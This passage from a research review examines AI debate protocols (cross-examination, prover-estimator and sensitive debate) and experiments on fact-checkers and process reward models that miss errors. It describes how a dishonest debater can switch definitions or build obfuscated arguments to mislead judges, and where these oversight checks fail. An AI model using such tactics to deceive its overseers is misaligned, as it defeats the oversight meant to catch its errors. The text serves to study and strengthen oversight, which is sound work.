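The team's answer was cross-examination. Each time a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning best defends the part of the argument under attack. The questioning takes place outside the main debate and uses none of the judge's time, but a debater can quote the answers to the judge.

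In the team's worked example, the honest side asks the dishonest side to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The dishonest side answers that the number must be greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim of two primes is false, and the honest side disputes it. If the dishonest side had said that both ends count, the honest side would have disputed the addition instead.

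In the flood example, a dishonest debater argues that the house stays dry because the floor is at 3.50 m and the crest is at 3.20 m. The opponent applies the method by asking the copy that made the claim about the floor which zero the 3.50 m is measured from.

| Answer from the copy | What the opponent does next |
|---|---|
| NGVD 29 | Accepts the height and disputes the comparison, quoting the forecast's datum and the shift of 0.46 m |
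| NAVD 88, or "the same zero as the forecast" | Disputes the height, quoting the certificate |
| Different answers from different copies | Shows the judge the contradiction |
| No clear answer | Shows the judge that the debater won't say whether the two heights are comparable |

With only two heights, the opponent could ask the debater openly and get much the same result. The saved copy matters more in a long argument, where a debater who anticipates the attack has time to redefine terms.

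The opponent also needs evidence that the judge can trust. Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of a document that is too long for the judge to read, but they note that this works only if debaters can't fake what they reveal. Otherwise, a debater could win by inventing a datum label.

Evasion remains a weak point. The team hoped that a debater who refused to say whether a claim was true could not use the claim later, because the opponent could show the judge the refusal. But it thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. It also worried about training, because cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while staying coordinated with its own copies, and such a game may have no stable solution.

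### From PSPACE to NEXP

According to Barnes and Christiano, cross-examination in theory extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. NEXP contains everything in PSPACE and probably more.

The extension comes from removing ambiguity. Alice might describe a calculation whose intermediate states are too large to write out in the debate. She therefore gives only vague descriptions of how a stretch of it begins, what state it reaches halfway and how it ends. A huge number of exact states may fit her description of the halfway point. Some of them follow from the beginning and others lead to the end, but if Alice's answer is wrong, there may be no state that does both. If Bob attacks the first half, she can name a state that follows from the beginning, and if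 he attacks the second, she can name one that leads to the end.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask an early copy of Alice about any single bit of the halfway state. The copy doesn't know which half Bob will attack, so it does best to answer from one fixed state. That state can't fit both halves, so Bob attacks a half it doesn't fit. If Alice later changes a bit, he can quote the copy's answer. Repeating this narrows the dispute to a single step that the judge can read.

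This argument relies on the debaters being copies of each other, so that Bob knows how Alice will answer. Like the PSPACE result, it also relies on the debaters having unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA. This class contains roughly the problems whose solutions are short enough to write out and check in full, with the help of some random choices. The flood argument is well within that limit, but a debate about it can still fail if no one thinks to ask about the datum.

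There is little practical evidence for cross-examination. The team reported that the method seemed promising in several examples, but it preferred quick internal trials to statistical comparisons, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. It isn't possible to save a copy of a person, so human debaters had to go back and replay part of a debate when an answer surprised the opponent. Another proposal was to bring in a teammate who had read only the earlier part.

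In later trials, debaters could also ask a person who hadn't seen the debate what the original question meant. Barnes and Christiano added this role because they didn't want debates to revolve around definitions, and they thought ambiguous questions were mostly a product of their experimental setup. This was a sensible way to study physics arguments, but it removed ambiguity in the question, which is one source of definition mismatches in ordinary work. Someone who asks how much warming is left before 1.5 °C may not know that the answer depends on the base period.

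### When both debaters make the same mistake

A dishonest debater in these examples knows about both meanings and switches between them, whereas the owner in the flood example doesn't know there are two. Debate should still work if only one debater has made this honest mistake, because the opponent can ask about the datum and quote the certificate.

Cross-examination can expose a debater who deliberately switches between two meanings, but not an honest mistake that every copy of the model makes consistently. Suppose two copies both assume that the floor height is measured from NAVD 88. If they choose their own answers, both say that the house stays dry, so they have nothing to debate. If someone cross-examines them anyway, every copy gives the same answer, and the judge sees no contradiction because they all use the same meaning.

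Agreement between debaters can even make the error look more reliable. The OpenAI team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and therefore to believe any claim that both debaters accepted. The rule is reasonable for catching lies, since an honest debater would object to them, but it also leads judges to accept a misunderstanding that both debaters share.

Shared misunderstandings may be common. Different models made many of the same errors when Wu and Xiao withheld definitions, and two copies of one model would probably share even more. Experiments can miss these errors. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a more cooperative method, but only on questions where two expert models initially disagreed. This excludes any question where both experts misread a definition in the same way and reached the same answer.

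Assigning debaters opposite answers might help. A debater that has to argue that the house floods needs a reason, and looking for one may lead it to the datum labels it ignored when it answered freely. This is an advantage over asking the same model twice, provided the labels are still available.

Barnes and Christiano don't claim to solve this problem. They want a way to learn whatever a model knows, because they are concerned about harm from models that understand a plan's consequences but don't report them. They therefore treat a mistake that neither debater knows about as a matter of competence and out of scope, although the homeowner's floor gets wet whether or not the debaters know.

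### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters may also know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument an obfuscated argument and had no fix for the problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A fast test shows that it has smaller factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if they could always tell which, they could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate, because the dishonest argument looks so different from the honest one. They worried more about the physics questions because, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct a convincing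 obfuscated argument for every one of them.

They also give a general method for defending a false claim *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". Because *F* is false, the implication is false if *A* is true and true if *A* is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false. The debater needn't know which one. Splitting each assertion again in a similar way doubles the number of steps and still leaves only one that is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and an opponent who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

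A definition mismatch could produce the same situation by accident. An engineer's model might combine 1,000 surveyed heights, one of them still in the old datum, and predict a flood in a street that everyone knows stayed dry. Both debaters know that something is wrong, and they can easily find the mismatched height if each one is labelled with its datum. Without the labels, all the heights look equally plausible, and the honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere.

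*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps. However, debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, instead of expanding only the disputed part. The extra writing might be worthwhile for definition mismatches, because a complete argument has room to label every fact with the definition it uses.

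### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different method, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats with that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

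Alice's reward in the final round is the gap between Bob's estimate and the truth, which counts in her favour if she named the right direction and against her if she didn't. In a simplified case, she has four subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.75. Alice picks one and says that the estimate is too low. Three times out of four, the subclaim is true and she gains 0.25. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.75. Her average reward is

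0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0,

so hiding a flaw that she can't find herself earns her nothing. If all four subclaims were true and she knew it, the same move would earn 0.25 every time.

The method requires that honest arguments not depend too heavily on any one subclaim. A number ρ measures this dependence. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose an argument claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all *n* of its subclaims to be true, ρ is *n*.

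Calculations with measurements usually need every part to be right. A single height in the wrong datum can reverse the conclusion about the house. If an argument has *d* levels with *q* subclaims at each split, training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to produce a useful signal, while checking the whole tree takes about *q*^*d* steps. When every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals *q* and the advantage disappears. If Alice has only arguments of this kind, she can lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method then rejects sound arguments rather than rewarding false ones. A later revision corrected the definition of stability in their main theorem.

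Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) gave a less technical account in *Prover-Estimator Debate* and discussed it with readers. Barnes praised the formal work but said the method doesn't solve her original examples of obfuscated arguments. Irving explained that any scheme of this kind works only if Bob knows what Alice knows, so a much stronger or very different Alice might get past him. That condition protects against concealment but makes shared mistakes more likely, since two debaters with the same knowledge have the same gaps.

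### One term in two subclaims

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem very close to a definition mismatch as a threat to debate. The paper outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe because debate training has made it honest. Part of the argument compares debate with an imaginary process that expands every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every endpoint. This process would take too much computation to run. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers with far less computation, so it can be no more reliable than this process.

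They warn that the process might fail if a debater defines the same term differently in different subclaims. If the judges see only the endpoints, each may approve a claim that is true under its own definition. In the flood example, separate judges would approve the two heights, and none would have to decide whether both were measured from the same datum. Perfect debaters and unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because none of the endpoints is false.

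Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination avoids this failure but prover-estimator debate, the example in their sketch, does not. They hope a future protocol will combine the strengths of both. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper contains one related rule. In the final round, Alice has to answer without any other context from the debate, which forces her answers about the basic facts to be consistent. But "the floor is at 3.50 m" and "the crest is at 3.20 m" are already consistent, so the rule doesn't make her say what "at" means in each.

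They also propose checking an agent's finished research paper by debating questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. They acknowledge that this may miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, and suggest also debating the agent's actions while it prepares the paper. Debating these actions could catch an agent dropping a datum label from its notes, if a debater recognises why the label matters.

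A more recent protocol still leaves this gap. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using weights he calculates from the structure of the argument. If Alice's answer is wrong, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to a subclaim that she has also answered wrongly. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

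The proof relies on a rule for combining subclaims that everyone accepts in advance. The rule must give the right conclusion whenever the answers to the subclaims are right, and people must be able to verify this easily. A wrong conclusion then means that at least one subclaim has a wrong answer for Bob to find. But if the subclaims define a term differently, the conclusion can be wrong even when every answer is right.

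For example, 66 of 99 studies might report that a drug works, with 33 meaning that patients lived longer and the other 33 meaning that tumours shrank. A majority vote concludes that the drug works, although only a third of the studies support each meaning. At least 17 of the 66 reports would have to be false to overturn the vote, and Bob would then have about a one in four chance of picking a false one each time. But every report is true under its own definition, so he could check all 66 and find no false ones.

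Li and colleagues let the rule reject a bad split, in which case Alice loses immediately. The safeguard therefore depends on whoever checks that the 99 studies measure the same thing before Bob starts sampling. Bob can't raise the issue himself, because he can only object to the argument's sensitivity or pick a subclaim. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims support, and that question would let him raise it.

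## Experiments on fact-checkers given true parts and a false whole

An automatic fact-checker that checks each statement separately can approve every one and still miss an error like the one in the flood example. Researchers have tested such checkers on texts whose parts are true but which mislead as a whole because they merge two people, reorder events or widen the scope of a finding. None of the experiments isolates a mismatch of units or datums, so their relevance depends on how closely each manipulation resembles such a mismatch.

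### Two men named Dick Hanley

Wikipedia has articles on two men named Dick Hanley. One was a swimmer born in 1936, and the other, known for American football, died in 1970. Asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, Meta's Llama 2 described a single man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970.

Chiang and Lee (2024) used this biography in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* to criticise FActScore, a common measure of accuracy. FActScore splits a text into short facts, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. The biography scored 100%, because every fact in it is true of one Dick Hanley or the other.

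This error is close to a definition mismatch. "Dick Hanley" refers to two men, just as "3.50 m" can refer to two different heights, and the text combines facts about both men as if they were one. The model could have told them apart, because the passages it worked from had titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". It dropped the label, as the owner of the house in Broward County dropped the datum. Unlike a height, which can be converted from one datum to another, one man's date of death can't be converted into the other's.

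Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for several people, an average of 4.6 per name. For each name, they gave language models five retrieved passages and asked for a biography. They also designed a stricter score, D-FActScore, which groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the real person who best fits the group, and checks the whole group against that person's page. Three annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

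| Model | Each fact checked separately | Facts checked against one person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama gets a higher accuracy score than Tulu on the first metric but a lower one on the second. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages but worse at telling the people apart. A developer who chose between the two models by the first score would pick the model that mixed people up more.

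The stricter score was more lenient when OpenAI models did the grouping and checking. Llama scored 86.4% instead of 78.4%, and the gap between its two scores shrank from 16.4 points to 8.9. The automatic version counted nearly the same number of people in each biography as the annotators did, so most of the difference probably arose in later steps.

The same idea could work for the flood. A checker would group the two heights, because a reader would assume they share a datum, and then check both in NAVD 88. The floor height of 3.50 m would fail that check. But the checker would need a source that gives the floor height in NAVD 88, or a way to convert it. Chiang and Lee had an easier task because Wikipedia has a separate page for each person. They expect more trouble with sources from the wider web.

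The models in that study date from 2023. Newer ones seem to tell people apart well when they have enough context. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether models could determine if names in historical sources about the Mongol world referred to the same person. On five items where different people had identical names, all five models got every item wrong when they saw only the names. With context from the sources, their accuracy on 98 cross-language comparisons ranged from 88% to 100%. Five items is a very small sample, but the failure is unsurprising because identical names contain no information that could distinguish the people.

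### True events in the wrong order

In another example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who breaks up with him and later goes out with John. An altered version puts her going out with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Every event described happened, but the new order shifts the blame to Amy.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a benchmark of stories that present true events in a false order. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new account one event at a time, and was instructed to treat each event as happening after everything already written.

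The difficulty level of a false story depended on the share of its event pairs that were in the wrong order. A story with ten events has 45 pairs. The easiest false version reverses 80% to 90% of them, while the hardest reverses 5% to 15%, or three to six pairs. Annotators checked 200 of the false stories and found that the events themselves were unchanged in nearly all of them.

The scores below show how often an evaluator rated a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50%.

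| Evaluator | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini reading the whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

The first two rows use the same model, so the difference comes from the method. Splitting the text into facts lowered the model's detection performance from weak to about chance level. This experiment directly supports the argument that decomposing a claim need not preserve truth.

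DoveScore is a method that Zheng and colleagues designed to fix this. It checks each fact, then has the model sort the true events by their order in the source and again by their order in the summary. The more the two orders differ, the lower the score. If *α* is the share of facts that are events and *D* is the share of event pairs in the wrong order, a summary made entirely of true facts scores

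*α*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *α*).

Suppose eight of a summary's ten facts are events. If 85% of the pairs are reversed, the score is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.32, far below the 1.0 of a correct summary. If only 10% are reversed, the score is 0.92, and a correct summary could score just as low if the model makes a mistake or two in checking it. On the hardest stories, DoveScore did no better than GPT-4o mini reading the whole text, and on average it did only about one point better. Telling a checker which relation to examine didn't make it reliable, although GPT-4o mini was the only commercial model tested and much stronger ones now exist.

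Reordered events are less like a definition mismatch than merged identities are. The altered text gives a sequence that the source contradicts, and the events aren't described under different conventions. Two diaries that count days from different starting dates would be a closer match, but the benchmark has no such case.

Checkers can also make errors when they keep claims whole. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a recurring error in which a system treated a claim with several parts as a single unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of them. *TriQua* (2026) splits claims but keeps qualifiers attached to each extracted fact. A fact about the house would then read "the floor is at 3.50 m, measured from NGVD 29". This preserves the label, but a checker that verifies one fact at a time would still need a separate step to compare labels.

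### When the most prominent part is true

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary tests make fact-checkers look more thorough than they are. Test builders usually create a false claim by changing a number, reversing a trend or swapping a name. A checker can reject such a claim by examining only its most prominent part. Proper checking requires evidence for every part, but on ordinary tests this shortcut gives the same verdicts.

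The researchers built claims whose most prominent part is true and whose error lies elsewhere, typically in how pieces of evidence fit together. One claim concerns a breast cancer trial for women whose tumours were HER2-positive (a subtype of the disease) and larger than 2 cm. Both criteria in the claim are correct, but its statement that women are eligible "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background" is false because the trial accepted only Japanese women.

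The researchers started from true claims in three existing benchmarks, which draw on charts, clinical trial reports and tables from scientific papers. For each claim, GPT-5-mini listed five plain facts from the source. It then wrote three statements relating those facts to one another, and three broader conclusions drawn from those statements. It altered one of the statements or conclusions and wrote a false claim that followed from the change, leaving the five facts untouched. One of the researchers reviewed all 685 results and kept 583. Most of those rejected were ambiguous.

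Eight commercial models then judged these claims and about 200 ordinary false claims of each kind, with access to the source. The averages in the table are calculated from the models' individual results.

| Source | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected | Range of losses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 90.3% | 81.3% | 5.4 to 14.2 |
| Tables | 89.7% | 81.5% | 2.0 to 15.0 |
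| Charts | 86.0% | 72.6% | 4.8 to 26.7 |

Every model did worse on the new claims for every kind of source. GPT-5.4's performance fell the least on average, and Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest single drop, on charts. The models still caught most of the false claims, but they missed roughly twice as many as before.

Larger models did better, but a gap remained. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model rejected 93.6% of ordinary false claims about clinical trials but only 73.4% of false claims built from true parts. On tables, with randomness turned off, the gap was nearly 60 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and 8 points for the largest.

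The new claims tend to be longer, which might have made them more convincing. To test this, Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each source in a longer, more formal style, and the models rejected them about as often as before. A general willingness to accept claims that combine several facts is harder to rule out and may explain part of the loss, because the models also accepted true claims of this kind more readily than ordinary true claims.

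Widening the scope of a finding is close to a definition mismatch. The invented burglary rate has a similar error, since it combines a count for one area with the population of a larger one. Some of the false claims about tables are even closer to a definition mismatch because they compare figures with inconsistent baselines. The instructions to GPT-5-mini also list units among the possible sources of error. But the results aren't broken down by type of error, so they don't show how well the models caught these mistakes.

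The test is probably easier in one respect than a real definition mismatch, because the mistake is stated explicitly. A single line of the eligibility criteria contradicts the claim about the cancer trial. The mistake about the house was an unwritten assumption that both heights used the same datum.

### Facts or relations

A checker usually needs the source to catch errors. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three AI judges on ordinary errors, with and without the source. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone) was 57% to 59% without the source, barely better than guessing, and 78% to 80% with it. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for a missing source.

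In another of their tests, the judge found nearly as many of the errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as it did with the full text. This shortcut is riskier for definition mismatches, because the passage most relevant to a floor height is the line that gives the height, and the datum it is measured from may be defined pages away.

Liu and colleagues' models missed errors even though they had the source. They might have overlooked the relevant facts, or found them but failed to combine them. To find out which, the researchers gave the eight models increasing help with the new false claims. The first version added only the list of plain facts, the second also included the statements relating those facts, and the third added the broader conclusions.

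In the flood example, the plain facts would be the two heights and their datums. A relation would be that the datums have different zeros, and the conclusion would be that the heights can't be compared without a conversion.

With only the list of facts, the models' accuracy stayed level on clinical trials, rose slightly on tables and fell on charts. Adding the relations helped on all three. With the conclusions as well, the models rejected nearly all the false claims about trials and tables, but on charts they only returned to the level they had reached without help. The researchers suggest that written descriptions of a chart may interfere with reading the image.

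The experiment suggests that a model can have both datum labels listed in front of it and still not compare them, even though in theory they are all it needs to reject the subtraction. This is the study's most useful result for anyone designing an overseer. A system that only gives the checker the labels may catch fewer errors than its designers expect, and one that also states how the labels relate could do much better.

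The help was rather generous, though, because the researchers had made each false claim by altering one of the relations or conclusions, and they gave the models the correct version of that statement. In the cancer example, the list of relations includes "Eligibility is restricted to Japanese women with primary invasive breast cancer", which refutes the claim. The gain shows that models can use the right relation once they have it, but in practice a person or system has to work out which of the many possible relations in a document matters.

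### Why stricter instructions traded one error for another

Liu and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3.0 Flash could combine the facts if given different instructions. The lenient instructions were not to reject a claim merely because evidence was missing, and the strict ones were to reject any claim with an unsupported part. In two further versions, the model first had to break the claim into the smallest statements it depended on, then apply the lenient or the strict rule to each.

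With the strict instructions, the model caught more of the new false claims, especially when given the list of statements, but it also rejected more true ones. Even with the strictest version, it was less accurate than it had been on ordinary false claims.

Suppose a checker reads 100 true claims and 100 false ones. It strongly doubts 50 of the false claims and 5 of the true ones, and mildly doubts another 25 of each. If it rejects only the claims it strongly doubts, it accepts 50 false claims and rejects 5 true ones. If a stricter instruction makes it also reject the claims it mildly doubts, it accepts 25 false claims and rejects 30 true ones. The total stays at 55 mistakes because the instruction lowers the amount of doubt needed for rejection but doesn't help the checker decide which of its mild doubts are justified.

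Differences in strictness also make some models look better than they are. On clinical trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 86.2% of the new false claims, while Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected only 73.9%. But Sonnet accepted 75.7% of the true claims, and Gemini accepted 86.1%. The averages of the two rates are nearly equal, at 81.0% for Sonnet and 80.0% for Gemini. The researchers likewise conclude that the two models are about equally good at telling true claims from false ones and differ in how strict they are.

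That conclusion doesn't apply to all the models. On tables, the same average is 83% for GPT-5.4 and 63% for GPT-4o mini, a gap that strictness can't explain. Newer models may therefore have improved in a way that instructions alone could not achieve. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples of this kind, it became more inclined to reject claims but didn't reason better about them.

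An AI judge also scored how thoroughly the models' written reasoning covered each part of a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini's reasoning averaged 91 when it correctly rejected a new false claim and 65 when it wrongly accepted one. With the strict instruction, these averages were 94 and 63, so the instruction seems to have made careful checks more careful without improving the poor ones. The scores are only rough evidence. They correlated moderately with a human's scores, at about 0.47, and one of the four criteria was whether the verdict took account of the gaps found, which lowers the score of any wrong acceptance.

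The last experiment applied the same instructions to reasoning instead of claims. GPT-4o mini answered 198 graduate-level science questions and then checked its own solutions. The results below are derived from the published counts.

| Instruction | Wrong solutions rejected (of 129) | Real error identified | Correct solutions rejected (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 19 | 26 |
| Strict | 88 | 24 | 30 |

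The model rejected most of the wrong solutions but usually misidentified the error. That might not matter much when choosing among finished answers, but process supervision has to penalise the step that went wrong. If a checker rejected the flood chain over the reading of the certificate, the reasoner would learn nothing about datums. GPT-4o mini is an old and small model, and the errors were ordinary mistakes in science problems, so the proportions are weak evidence about current systems.

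### From an accurate finding to a false claim

Models wrote most of the false claims in these experiments. An older dataset, *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), uses health misinformation that people spread. Annotators used articles by professional fact-checkers to reconstruct 184 arguments that lead from an accurate scientific finding to a false claim.

One argument is that COVID-19 vaccines interfere with DNA repair because a laboratory study found that the virus's spike protein does. To accept this, a reader has to treat the virus's spike protein and the vaccine's as the same thing. This comes close to a definition mismatch, because "spike protein" has a narrower scope in the study than in the claim. The annotators classified such gaps as ambiguity, which includes equivocation, or as false equivalence, and often accepted both.

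GPT-4 received the claim, the finding and the detail from the study that exposed the gap, and had to state the missing faulty premise and name the fallacy. Its first choice of fallacy was right for 32% of the gaps, compared with 13% for random guessing. It identified at least one fallacy correctly in 57% of the arguments, compared with 26% for random guessing. When the researchers supplied the faulty premise, GPT-4 classified 74% correctly. Part of that improvement is due to the wording, since the annotators had written each premise to fit a particular fallacy. Even so, the result is consistent with the idea that an error is much easier to recognise once someone has written down the hidden premise.

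Every claim in the dataset was false, so GPT-4 didn't have to detect that anything was wrong. The follow-up *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) came closer to real fact-checking by replacing the simplified details with passages from the studies. Fact-checking models struggled to refute the claims using these passages, which could even mislead language models into accepting the claims.

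The passages show why the task became harder. One false claim is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The simplified version of the evidence states that the study used cell cultures. The original passage says that researchers infected "Vero E6 cells", a laboratory line of monkey kidney cells, and does not mention that the result might not apply to people. Readers can recognize this limitation only if they know what the label means, just as they can recognize "NGVD 29" on a certificate as a warning only if they have heard of the datum.

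## Experiments on process reward models

Process supervision became prominent in 2023, when Lightman and colleagues found that a model trained on labels for each step picked correct solutions to maths problems more often than one trained only on final answers. Later benchmarks test whether process reward models can find the wrong step, which is harder. These benchmarks consist mostly of maths problems, and none has a category for mismatched units, datums or reference frames. Their nearest categories are contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from another domain, missing conditions and bad combinations of sound conclusions.

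### Choosing good answers and finding bad steps

A PRM can be good at choosing answers without being good at finding errors. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) had seven PRMs choose the best of eight solutions to each problem in two collections of maths problems. Their average success rates ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%. When the same PRMs had to find wrong steps, they scored between 47.0 and 65.5 on a scale where random guessing scores 50. Math-Shepherd-7B, the worst of the seven at finding wrong steps, was slightly better at choosing answers than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best at finding them.

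The two abilities were weakly related in a larger comparison of 13 PRMs on four collections, with a rank correlation of 0.28. A PRM can choose well as long as it tends to give higher scores to solutions with right answers, even if it does so because of a confident style or a familiar method. Success at choosing answers first drew attention to process supervision, but it is therefore weak evidence that a PRM would notice a bad joining step.

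A solution can also contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, in which case outcome supervision would reward it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROCESSBENCH*, collected 3,400 solutions by 12 language models to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to problems in Omni-MATH, the harder of two olympiad-level collections.

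### Locating the first error

ProcessBench contains errors that models made themselves, which makes it more realistic than tests with errors inserted on purpose. In one problem, a model has to find the angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and ends up with 28°. That rule is true of sines. The corresponding rule for cosines is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives the right answer, 152°.

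Using a rule for sines on a cosine is a little like treating a height above one datum as a height above another. But the model's solution includes the false rule, so anyone who knows trigonometry can reject that line without reading the rest, whereas the flood chain has no line that can be rejected on its own.

Zheng and colleagues compared PRMs with critics, which are ordinary language models prompted to find the first wrong paragraph in a solution. Each score below is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must identify the first wrong paragraph, and its accuracy on error-free ones. A checker that approves every solution therefore scores zero.

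| Checker | Type | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH | Average of four collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The best critics did better than the PRMs, and the gap was wider on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the critics reasoning before judging, whereas these PRMs give a score directly. That could matter for definition mismatches too, since a critic can first check which datum each height uses. All of these checkers date from 2024. A later PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, averaged 73.5, above GPT-4o but well below o1-mini.

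The way Zheng and colleagues selected solutions limits what the benchmark can show about definition mismatches. They discarded any solution with a wrong final answer if the experts found no wrong step in it. If a solution reached a wrong answer by combining correct facts stated under different definitions, and the experts didn't notice the change of definition, Zheng and colleagues would have discarded it.

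Fewer than 1% of the solutions were of this kind, mostly for olympiad problems. Some of them probably contained an ordinary error that the experts had overlooked, or had a faulty reference answer. The low figure suggests that hidden mismatches are rare in mathematics. However, the researchers also dropped solutions on which no three of up to five experts agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions in total, so the hardest cases are probably underrepresented.

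### Where the labels come from

Zheng and colleagues suspect that the weaker PRMs performed worse because of their training labels. Math-Shepherd and similar PRMs learned from Monte Carlo labels. These labels reflect the abilities of the model that writes the continuations, so they may not suit solutions by other models. They are also less reliable on hard problems, where wrong steps often lead to right answers.

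The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, averaged 56.5, compared with between 26.6 and 42.1 for the five PRMs from other developers. Some of those five were built on other language models, so the labels weren't the only difference. Later results also show that human labels aren't essential. Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5, on about 1.5 million automatic annotations. The team used consensus filtering, which keeps labels on which different labelling methods agree.

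This kind of filtering has a drawback for definition mismatches, which is easiest to see in the training data for PathFinder-PRM, the model that Pala and colleagues built. About 55,000 of its 400,000 training examples came from a collection with Monte Carlo labels. A language model also judged these steps, and the researchers kept an example only if the model's verdict was compatible with the Monte Carlo label. They also dropped steps that people had marked as wrong if the language model found no fault in them.

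If this collection included the flood chain, the subtraction would get a negative Monte Carlo label, but a language model reading it without the datum labels would mark it correct. The filter would delete the example because the two judgments conflict.

Most of the labels that such a filter deletes may well be mistakes, and removing them probably improves a PRM on ordinary errors. But when the text doesn't reveal a mismatch in definitions, a conflict of this kind is the only sign of it. A PRM trained on the remaining examples learns only about errors that the labelling model could recognise. Setting the conflicting examples aside for a person to check against the sources would keep that information, although it would take much more work.

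### Errors sorted by kind

Unlike ProcessBench, PRMBench sorts errors by type, so it can show which types PRMs miss. Song and colleagues took correct solutions from the dataset that Lightman and colleagues had released and had GPT-4o insert a particular kind of error into each. PRMBench has 6,216 test cases in nine categories, one of which contains only correct solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable.

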